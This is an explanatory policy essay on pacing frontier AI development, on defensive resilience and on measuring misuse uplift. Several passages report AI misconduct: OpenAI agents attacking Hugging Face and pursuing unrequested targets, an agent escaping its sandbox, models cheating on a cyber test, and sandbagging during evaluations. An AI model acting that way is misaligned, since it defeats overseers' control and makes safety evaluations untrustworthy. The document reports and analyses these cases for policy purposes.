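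Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models, with no end date, until it has better misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, and this has delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

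Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would halve that lead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. On that estimate, a six-week delay now holds back roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have in 2025. But six weeks allows no more safety work than it did then, unless AI has sped up that work too.

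Anthropic used some of the delay to reassign staff. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that dozens of technical staff had already left the core capability teams for alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. The transfer probably deserves more weight than the later date, because a company loses very little by postponing a training run if its engineers spend the wait preparing a larger one, and engineers who now work on classifiers can't prepare one.

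### What the companies propose for everyone

Amodei first made his case for slowing down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the making of its own successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

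He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. He believes "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable would greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. This answers the common objection that nobody knows what to do with the extra time, but it supports slowing down only while the research is productive.

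His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as banks sometimes have supervisors working on site. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

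The November essay turns the plan into an outline for legislation. Amodei wants companies to assess their models' risks, government agencies or organisations they license to run mandatory tests, and evaluators to work inside the companies. He also wants a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to slow frontier development as a whole. To slow the frontier, he considers having Congress either restrict the computing power that companies use for AI research or forbid them to train or deploy models beyond certain thresholds until safety and security have improved to match. He prefers the thresholds because they would let a company move faster by building better safeguards, which a cap on computing power would not.

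The speed limit is the most specific proposal. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier developer. How much this would slow progress depends on how often developers finish new models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, gives release dates of 22 September for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9 November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, an interval of 48 days. If Anthropic finished a frontier model that often, a 14-day wait would cover 29% of the interval. A 60-day wait would be longer than the interval, so researchers would always be working with a model at least one generation old. They could still use that older model, so they would lose only the added usefulness of the newer one.

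Amodei nevertheless considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

The concern about authoritarian states is a good objection to a halt that binds only American companies, but a weaker one to a treaty that includes China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, he disagrees with advocates of a halt mainly about whether such an agreement is possible. If he would not, his argument has to rest on the benefits of AI and on his belief that it can be made safe, which thezvi complains he does not explain.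 The explanation matters because the conditional view is attractive only if adequate safeguards can be built. If they can't, the delay never ends and becomes the halt that Amodei rejects.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want the leading developers to accept limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman would measure progress mainly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond human understanding.

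Amodei ties his speed limit to the use of AI in research, while Altman and Brockman tie theirs to the gap between AI and people. Neither limit targets misuse. Like a ban on superintelligence, a limit set relative to people could still permit a model that is very good at breaking into banks. Requiring safeguards before each threshold could also cover misuse, but Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to test control, specifically whether people can still monitor what models do.

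Their proposal is also less complete. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Amodei at least suggests that new legislation could let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted.

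### Misuse or the models' own conduct

The table sorts the reasons the companies gave for the 2026 delays by whether the concern was misuse, the models' own behavior or both.

| Decision | What the developer held back | Stated reason | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Work on Astra without stricter controls | Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | Both |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of training for release | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible rating | Both |
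| OpenAI, early September | Astra's strongest cyber functions | Astra was Critical | Misuse |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | An agent escaped its sandbox | Conduct |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Conduct |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Pretraining of its next models | Protection of weights, and alignment | Both |
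| Anthropic, 30 November | General release of new frontier models | Misuse classifiers not good enough | Misuse |
| Anthropic, 30 November | Full use of one model by its own staff | More testing, monitoring and controls needed | Mainly conduct |

Anthropic's pretraining delay belongs under both headings because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters, and poor alignment is a fault in the model itself. OpenAI's first pause also belongs under both because the ability to break into well-defended systems is dangerous whether it is used by a criminal or by an agent that has escaped from a test.

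Only two of the eight decisions were purely about misuse, and both restricted release rather than training. That is what one would expect if developers can add safeguards against misuse to a finished model. For someone concerned only about misuse, the events of 2026 therefore support delaying release after training much more than limiting training itself. The exception is theft of the weights, which can happen as soon as they exist.

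### Developers as their own judges

The companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide when the safeguards are adequate, and they can also change the thresholds. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy that before training a model at one safety level, it would define the next level and its warning signs. Obsolete found that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at the lower level in May 2025, the policy no longer contained the full promise. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was "outdated", that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for the next level. The reply is accurate, but the policy still lacked the detailed warning signs.

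Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will often be able to say that its lead is too small.

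A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead, which would leave the world no safer. Amodei believes that Anthropic does most good near the front, where rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers, a process he calls a "race to the top". He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In thezvi's view this is a poor bargain, because it encourages everyone to race towards superintelligence in return for safety standards that are still far too low.

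Since February, Anthropic has done more than its revised promise required. Its November delay did not depend on what competitors did, and Amodei has also pointed to Mythos, which the company held back from February to June. He thinks that this lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. But a voluntary delay is weaker protection than a required one, because the company can choose differently when the next model is more valuable or its rivals are closer.

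Tech Trenches questions whether outsiders can verify even the November delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough to begin. The company had already told investors, in the share-listing prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it was postponing pretraining by more than a month. Tech Trenches concludes that the delay is probably real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. It is more sceptical about the 14-day wait, which exempts safety work and lets Anthropic decide what counts as safety research rather than capability research.

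Anthropic also kept selling new models while it argued for a slowdown. Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* notes the same pattern across the industry. Amodei and Altman both insist that pacing does not mean stopping. The releases are consistent with that position, but they make it difficult for outsiders to tell whether the pace has changed.

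Amodei accepts the general criticism. He wrote in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", so he wants legislation. Until there is a law, the main check is the outside evaluators the companies have let in. METR's finding that Anthropic's development had roughly doubled in speed shows that outsiders can learn and publish important things. But thezvi reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. Evaluators also have no power to stop a training run if they see a problem.

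OpenAI's main answer is that one company can't solve the problem. Altman and Brockman write that the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Common rules would remove much of that disadvantage. But Altman has also said that companies don't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to start earning the public's confidence. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August, John Strand, who owns a security firm, complained to Infosecurity Magazine that the same companies had spent more than a year warning everyone else about the need for safeguards without putting them in place themselves.

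## The case for continued growth with stronger defences

Some people would let AI models keep improving, rather than halt or conditionally delay them, and focus on protecting what attackers target, such as hospital computers, company email and the firms that make synthetic DNA. They accept that AI is dual-use but see this as a reason for continued growth. They argue that if the same ability serves both attack and defence, and attackers already have some of it, defenders need more.

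Supporters of this view have different priorities. The Trump administration regards American leadership in AI as a form of security. Companies that publish their models' weights, as Meta did with Llama 3, favour wide and open access. Several academics and technologists want more resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They all want developers to keep improving models, but they disagree about who should have access to them.

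### Protecting the target

Attackers will keep the models they already have even if training stops, so society needs better defences either way, and those defences work against harm from every source. In the invented figures used earlier, a halt prevents 6 of 10 units of added harm if developers outside the limit supply the other 4. If existing models cause another 5 units, defences that stopped 40% of all harm would prevent 6 of the 15 units, as much as the halt, and people would keep the benefits of stronger models. The comparison depends on whether defences can stop that much harm and how much they would cost.

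Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest argument for relying on defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which spreads gradually and stays under human control. They argue that it is often impossible to tell from a request to a model whether it is harmful, because the harm depends on how the answer is used. An attacker trying to break into a company's systems by email might search social media for personal details, choose employees to target, write each one a convincing message and use the passwords they give away. If the attacker asks a model to write one of those messages, nothing in the request shows whether the message is for theft or marketing. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop the attack.

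The example supports the case for stronger defences. A request for help making a virus spread more easily is suspicious from most people, and a developer that checks its customers' identities has some of the information the model lacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that in software, better models tend to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for flaws first. Google, for instance, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source code. If developers made models useless at finding flaws, defenders would lose this help, while determined attackers would train their own models.

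Narayanan and Kapoor have less evidence that defending the target is less burdensome than limiting AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they compare limits on AI with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Inspectors could watch for enriched uranium, but Narayanan and Kapoor see no such physical bottleneck in AI. They call resilience far less burdensome, but don't quantify the burden of either policy. Data centres may also provide a physical bottleneck. Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI company Tzafon, told R&D World (2026) that governments could track their construction much as they track uranium enrichment. The largest data centres are hard to hide and can draw a gigawatt or more.

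Limits may also restrain the wrong people, since criminals can ignore a licensing rule that responsible companies obey. A rule that leaves only a few companies with powerful models also gives those companies more control. It makes software less secure too, because when many programs rely on the same model, one flaw can expose all of them, much as a single worm could spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s. The risk of concentration is a better argument against licensing a few developers than against a halt. If the leaders stop at today's level, their rivals can catch up and the market becomes less concentrated, although whoever enforces the halt gains a great deal of power.

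The history of encryption partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it. Its history shows how much harm limiting a defensive tool can do, and is weaker evidence about limiting a tool that also finds ways to break in.

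### Leadership as security

The Trump administration argues from national power as well as protection. The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 aims to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and maintain American leadership in AI, according to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed Washington that spring by finding and exploiting flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to R&D World, the order responds to the prospect that an adversary will have these abilities before defenders do. On this view, slowing American developers would make that more likely.

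The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with defence. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting government systems. It told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. It also called for a Treasury-led clearinghouse in which government, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches in order of priority. The order provided no new money for this, but it asked budget officials to find out whether existing grant programmes had funds available for AI that detects vulnerabilities.

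The review of new models is voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer may choose those partners together with the government. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, describes this as 30 days of review before release, but the period comes before release to trusted partners, so the general public may wait longer. The government gets no power to stop a release, because the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licences or approvals.

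Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but cancelled the event. He told reporters that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, according to PBS. Mitchell adds that Trump had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that the May draft allowed 90 days of government access and that some in the industry had wanted 14. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026. At that pace, a 90-day review could have continued after the developer released a better model, while a 30-day review takes up about three-fifths of the gap.

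Someone can support this policy without thinking AI is an ordinary tool. The forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of AI but largely accepts their policy, arguing that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

However, a lead protects people only if defenders use it. If an American company finds a flaw in hospital software a month before a foreign rival could, the hospital benefits only if it installs the patch within that month.

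### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues for speeding up technologies that are better at protecting than at destroying, and for spreading them widely instead of entrusting them to a central authority. He does not want security to depend on one country staying ahead. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

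He imagines a new virus in 2042. Scientists sequence it, and people update their pocket devices to detect it in the air. Around 60% of people wear masks when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Air filters have already slowed the spread. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others and filters reduce this to two. If 60% of people then pass the virus to nobody, each case leads on average to 0.8 new ones, and the outbreak dies out. These defences work the same way whether the virus came from nature, an accident or a terrorist who used a chatbot.

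Few of these defences depend on a stronger general-purpose model, so Buterin's argument supports faster work on protection more directly than faster growth at the frontier. He opposes a general slowdown because technology has on balance greatly benefited people, and because anyone who cheated on the slowdown would get ahead. But he takes seriously the objection that AI may become dangerous within a few years, before the world has built such defences. His first remedy is to make users legally liable, and perhaps also the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks, so that owners have a reason to secure it.

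If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want industrial AI chips that keep working only while they receive weekly signatures from three international bodies. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Every chip would need the same signatures, so nobody could easily exempt a favoured army or company. In an emergency, he would accept a far more drastic stop than the leading developers have proposed. He regards the scheme as a stopgap because he expects a laptop to do within about five years what only a supercomputer can do today.

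### Where society can interrupt an attack

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides a more systematic way to look for defences. It divides an attack into five steps: a developer creates a capability, the capability reaches users, someone uses it, a first harm follows, and that harm has wider effects. Capability limits and access controls work at the first two steps. Adaptation takes the model and its spread as given and works at the other three, through avoidance, defence and remedy. The paper's main example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. In one version, the company makes arms and the criminal sells its secrets to a foreign state.

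| Step | In the example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A model learns to write convincing personal emails | Not building it, or training it to refuse |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access to the model | Staged access, or closing the accounts of people who break the rules |
| Use | The criminal sends the emails | Avoidance: hiding staff contact details, and credible threats of punishment |
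| First harm | An employee lets the criminal in | Defence: staff training, warnings about suspicious email, and few people with access to secret files |
| Wider effects | A foreign state exploits the secrets | Remedy: false documents on the servers, and incentives for experts not to work for that state |

Several imperfect measures can greatly reduce losses when combined. Suppose a gang attempts 100 attacks by email a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $1 million, for an expected loss of $10 million. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the cost of each success, the expected loss falls to $1.25 million. But if a stronger model then lets the gang send ten times as many emails, the loss rises to $12.5 million, which is more than the original $10 million.

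Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to limits on models, and they recommend staged access so that society has time to adapt. However, they expect limits to become harder to apply. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to an estimate they cite, 29 organisations had trained models with more computation than GPT-3. A limit at a fixed level of ability would eventually have to cover small firms and perhaps individuals.

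### Irreparable harm and slow defences

Backup power can keep a hospital running through a cyberattack, but compensating people after a pandemic does not undo the harm. Bernardi and colleagues concede that some dangers could do permanent damage if left unchecked even briefly.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a 2026 essay that defence against biological weapons can begin before an outbreak. They note that an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as information, so suppliers of synthetic DNA can screen their orders and governments can track access to dangerous materials. These measures also work against attackers who have never used AI. The argument holds as long as the physical steps stay difficult. If stronger models taught novices the practical skills too, the remaining checks would have to catch nearly every attacker, and a single failure could kill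 millions of people.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less persuasive on loss of control. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative and decline to assign it a probability, because there is neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model from which to calculate one. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats a 10% chance of extinction as a measurement. But building stronger models means accepting that unknown risk, whether or not anyone puts a number on it.

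They also expect organisations to catch bad behaviour early, because a system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. But the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested, and nobody had trusted them with access to that platform. In a talk the same month, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the normal-technology view is correct unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself. Amodei thinks AI has already begun to speed up the development of its successors.

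Even where repair is possible, defences may come too late. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. At one frontier release every 49 days, a hospital that took a year to replace a vulnerable system would face about seven new models from a single laboratory in that time. Defences also lagged in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that government action might have reduced the damage.

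Narayanan and Kapoor reply that limits gain too little time. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, they would rather prepare for dangerous abilities to spread than try to prevent it. But a few months can be valuable if defenders get the model first. R&D World reported that Mozilla used Mythos to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild intervention and think it could give defenders more time to prepare.

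*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a proposal for the United States, would extend that warning time beyond the particular software flaws covered by the clearinghouse in the June order. Developers and outside researchers would report dangerous new abilities to a government coordinator, who would pass the important reports to the agencies best able to prepare. Health agencies, for example, might learn that models had become much better at advising on pathogens before those models were widely available.

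Resilience also requires competent government. Legislators have to fund it, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of organisations have to act on warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US federal government is not known for its skill at this and that its record on resilience has been underwhelming so far. They want it to improve its ordinary policymaking, which would also help with later technologies. They warn that a society relying on limits will be unprepared when cheaper training makes them ineffective. This is sensible long-term advice, but a government choosing a policy this year still has to compare the defences it will actually build with the limits it could enforce.

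### Who should have the models

Supporters of continued growth disagree most about open-weight models. Bernardi and colleagues say that publishing weights encourages innovation, spreads decision-making power, weakens market concentration and lets outsiders examine the models. Mistral, a French developer, has released some models without safeguards so that users can test and refine their own moderation. Restricted release isn't completely secure either, since Meta's original Llama leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers on request. But people have already used open models to make fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

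Narayanan and Kapoor favour open releases because they promote competition and give more defenders useful tools. They admit that the same policy could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change the policy. However, governments cannot recall weights that have already been released, so a change would affect only later models.

Publishing a model gives it to attackers and defenders on the same day. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this was also true of fuzzers, and that defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems. A large software company can use that advantage, but a hospital that can't change the software it buys is in a much weaker position, and would probably gain more if the software's maker got the model before it was published.

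Open weights give rival countries the same model as rural hospitals, which is another drawback for an administration that wants to preserve an American lead. The June order does not forbid open release, and a developer could let the government test a model for 30 days before publishing it. But the order does little about Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's V4, whose developers have no obvious reason to volunteer for testing. R&D World judges that the cheap open-weight models fall below the order's threshold for now.

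Buterin objects to racing for a lead in AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should gain a decisive advantage and then make China accept limits. Buterin thinks this plan is risky and that any limits should apply to everyone equally.

Advocates of limits can argue that open models stay so close to the frontier only because governments allow their release, and that a ban would widen the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such a ban to lead to licences for each new model and then to controls on research, while hostile states would still catch up within months. They challenge supporters of these restrictions to specify where they would stop.

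## How a model's power to help and to harm is measured

Supporters of all three positions rely on estimates of how much a model helps attackers and defenders. These estimates come from five kinds of evidence, ranging from multiple-choice exams to records of actual crimes. Testers usually start with the methods furthest from real harm, such as exams, because they are quicker and cheaper than trials with hundreds of volunteers.

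### From exam questions to real misuse

A common test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions, written by experts, about knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how testers gave the test's chemistry questions to a new model called Beam. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%. Software records the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

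Such an exam does not test planning, correcting mistakes or guiding a person through a procedure. The Beam testers acknowledge that it does not assess whether a model would give hazardous help in a conversation, and *SciHazard* (2026) criticizes existing tests of scientific danger for mostly covering factual recall. High scores therefore tend to overstate danger. They can also be inflated if the model saw the questions during training. The data company Scale AI tried to avoid this in DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the US government and kept private. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the best of roughly 30 models answered about 67% correctly.

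A low score can be more informative than a high one. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests starting with cheap tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, then moving to more expensive ones if the result is worrying or unclear.

Agent tasks require the model to take actions. In a typical "capture the flag" exercise, a model gets a computer terminal and has to break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers only have to check whether it found the text, not judge how convincing an answer sounds. These exercises usually leave out the people who would notice an intruder and respond, although cyber ranges, which simulate whole networks, can include some defences. Without defenders, the results overstate a criminal's chances against a well-run company. Results understate those chances if testers give the model less time or poorer tools than a criminal would.

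Many dangerous tasks can't be scored by whether the model retrieves a hidden piece of text, so developers ask specialists to probe the model. A biosecurity expert might play a malicious user, ask a series of questions and grade the answers against a list of criteria. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, this can reveal whether the model's instructions are precise enough to follow. But it tends to overstate how much a model helps beginners, because an expert knows what to ask and recognises wrong answers that a novice might follow.

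When experts try to get past a model's safeguards, errors in their results more often understate the danger than overstate it. These experts, called a red team, may have only a few weeks, while criminals have as long as they like and can share tricks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends compensating by giving the red team extra access to the model or breaking a hard task into smaller ones. Some developers save experts' time by having another AI model grade the answers, but *SciHazard* warns that these graders lack specialist knowledge and rely on superficial features of the text.

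Controlled trials measure uplift directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, but they are hard to organise. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers invited more than 7,000 people to help test an unreleased model against ordinary internet access. Over 2,000 registered, and after checking each person's studies and experience, the researchers had 527 usable teams, spread over chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. They also tried to spread experience with chatbots evenly across the groups, so that skill with chatbots wouldn't give one group an advantage.

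The result depends heavily on what counts as success. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect on completing a multistage procedure. The 4.7 figure compares odds, not probabilities. If 10% of people succeeded without the model, their odds would be 1 to 9, and 4.7 times those odds would correspond to a success rate of about 34%, or 3.4 times the probability.

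Trials with people also have problems that drug trials can avoid. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), participants knew whether they had a model, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. People who know they have help may try harder or expect more of themselves. Anthropic also released a stronger model halfway through the study. The researchers let participants use it, but this seems to have mattered little, as only 11% did. A few participants also found exam questions posted online in full.

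A badly chosen task can hide uplift altogether. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) found that its pilot procedure did little to separate people with help from people without it. The paper recommends adding obstacles that are hard to diagnose without help, such as mislabelled samples, and recording success at several points. Adding obstacles makes a trial more sensitive, but it could exaggerate uplift if testers choose problems that models are good at and real attackers rarely meet.

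Trials probably understate what a determined attacker could do with the latest model, since volunteers have limited time and the model is often out of date by the time the results appear. But they overstate how much a new model adds if the comparison group has only a search engine and no older model.

Records of real misuse avoid the problems of simulation, but they are badly incomplete. Criminals hide their methods, and victims may never learn that a model was involved. The World Internet Conference found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Counts of known cases therefore tend to understate misuse, but they can overstate the harm AI has added, because a fraudster who used a chatbot might have committed the same fraud without one.

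Records are almost useless for estimating the rate of rare catastrophes. Even if catastrophes happened once a year on average, there would be about a 5% chance of going three years without one, so three years without a catastrophe can't rule out a rate that high. Records also can't cover a model that nobody has released yet.

### From a test result to a risk

To judge risk from a test result, someone must specify who would use the ability and for what. CSIS explains this with ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how much damage it would do. The ladder is the actor's resources, such as expertise, money, materials and access. AI can add missing rungs by writing code or explaining why an experiment failed. But it can't supply the centrifuges needed to enrich uranium,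 and a propagandist who uses it to generate a million messages still needs an audience that trusts them.

CSIS wants testers to identify which step toward harm a model helps an actor take and what obstacles remain. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines turn much the same idea into a procedure. Before training a model, its developer writes threat profiles, each naming an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. For each profile, the developer then estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, allowing for the number of such actors, the tools they already have and the barriers in their way. A criminal gang and a foreign state need separate profiles even if both would use a model to find flaws in software. *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the institute's parent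 agency, NIST, lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes in the 2025 draft.

A hypothetical attack shows why the chain of tasks matters. The attacker must complete all four steps, and each percentage is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones are complete.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without the model | 50% | 20% | 2% | 50% | 0.1% |
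| Model makes step 1 certain | 100% | 20% | 2% | 50% | 0.2% |
| Model raises step 3 to 6% | 50% | 20% | 6% | 50% | 0.3% |

A model can score perfectly on a test of step 1 alone and still at most double the novice's chance of carrying out the attack. The model in the third row increases that chance more, even though a novice using it still fails the hardest step 94% of the time.

Suppose novices make 1,000 attempts a year. In the third case, expected successes rise from one to three. Uplift is 0.2 percentage points as a difference and threefold as a ratio, but neither figure is enough to decide whether to release the model, because the harm from each success also matters. If each success is a fraud that costs $5,000, the model adds $10,000 a year in expected losses, which the benefits of almost any useful product would outweigh. The same uplift would add 200,000 expected deaths a year if each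 success killed 100,000 people. The model may also change the number of attempts. If it encourages another 1,000 people to try once each, expected successes rise from three to six, although uplift per attempt is the same.

A model's effect also depends on users' starting skill. Suppose a model raises experts' success rate from 18% to 21.6%. The ratio is only 1.2, but the gain of 3.6 percentage points is 18 times the novices' gain. If five experts each make one attempt a year, this adds 0.18 expected successes, far fewer than the two from the novices. With 100 experts, it would add 3.6. A developer who tested only novices or reported only ratios would miss the experts' larger gain.

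With the same figures, a controlled trial could easily miss the uplift. If each group had 100 novices, there is about a two-in-three chance that nobody in either group would succeed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 0.1% to 0.3% by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need nearly 8,000 people per group. Testing step 3 alone, with everyone starting from that point, would take about 400. This is a good reason to test single steps, but researchers then have to estimate the other steps to reach a figure for the whole attack. If any one of those estimates is off by a factor of ten, the final figure will be too.

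The choice of baseline matters just as much. The Beam testers concluded that their model's contribution to biological-weapons capability was "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". If an existing open-weight model had already raised the novices' chance of success to 0.29%, the new model would add only 0.1 expected successes a year instead of two. The 1.9 expected successes added by the earlier model would still matter in deciding whether to limit growth in general.

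### What a failed or passed test proves

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested. The tester may have worded the request badly, withheld a useful tool or stopped too soon, a problem researchers call weak elicitation. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends trying different prompts, building software around the model and training it further for the task. If an attacker could put in more effort than the testers did, the testers should account for that when they interpret the score. They should also test the model without its safeguards to distinguish inability from refusal, since an attacker may find a way around the safeguards.

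A model may also recognise that it is being tested and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) included a prompt that told models they were taking a benchmark and asked them to do their best. This may help, but a low score could still mean that the model lacks the ability or is hiding it.

If testers have made a serious effort and the model still can't complete a necessary step of an attack, or a task that experts consider much easier than the attack, it will probably fail at the whole attack. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe should therefore look for easy tests that it fails, and be wary of relying on hard ones.

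A high score can also mislead. According to CSIS, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, they obtained information that helped them cheat on the cybersecurity test they were taking. A score gained this way would overstate their skill at the test's tasks, although breaking into a real company is better evidence of cyber ability than the test could have provided.

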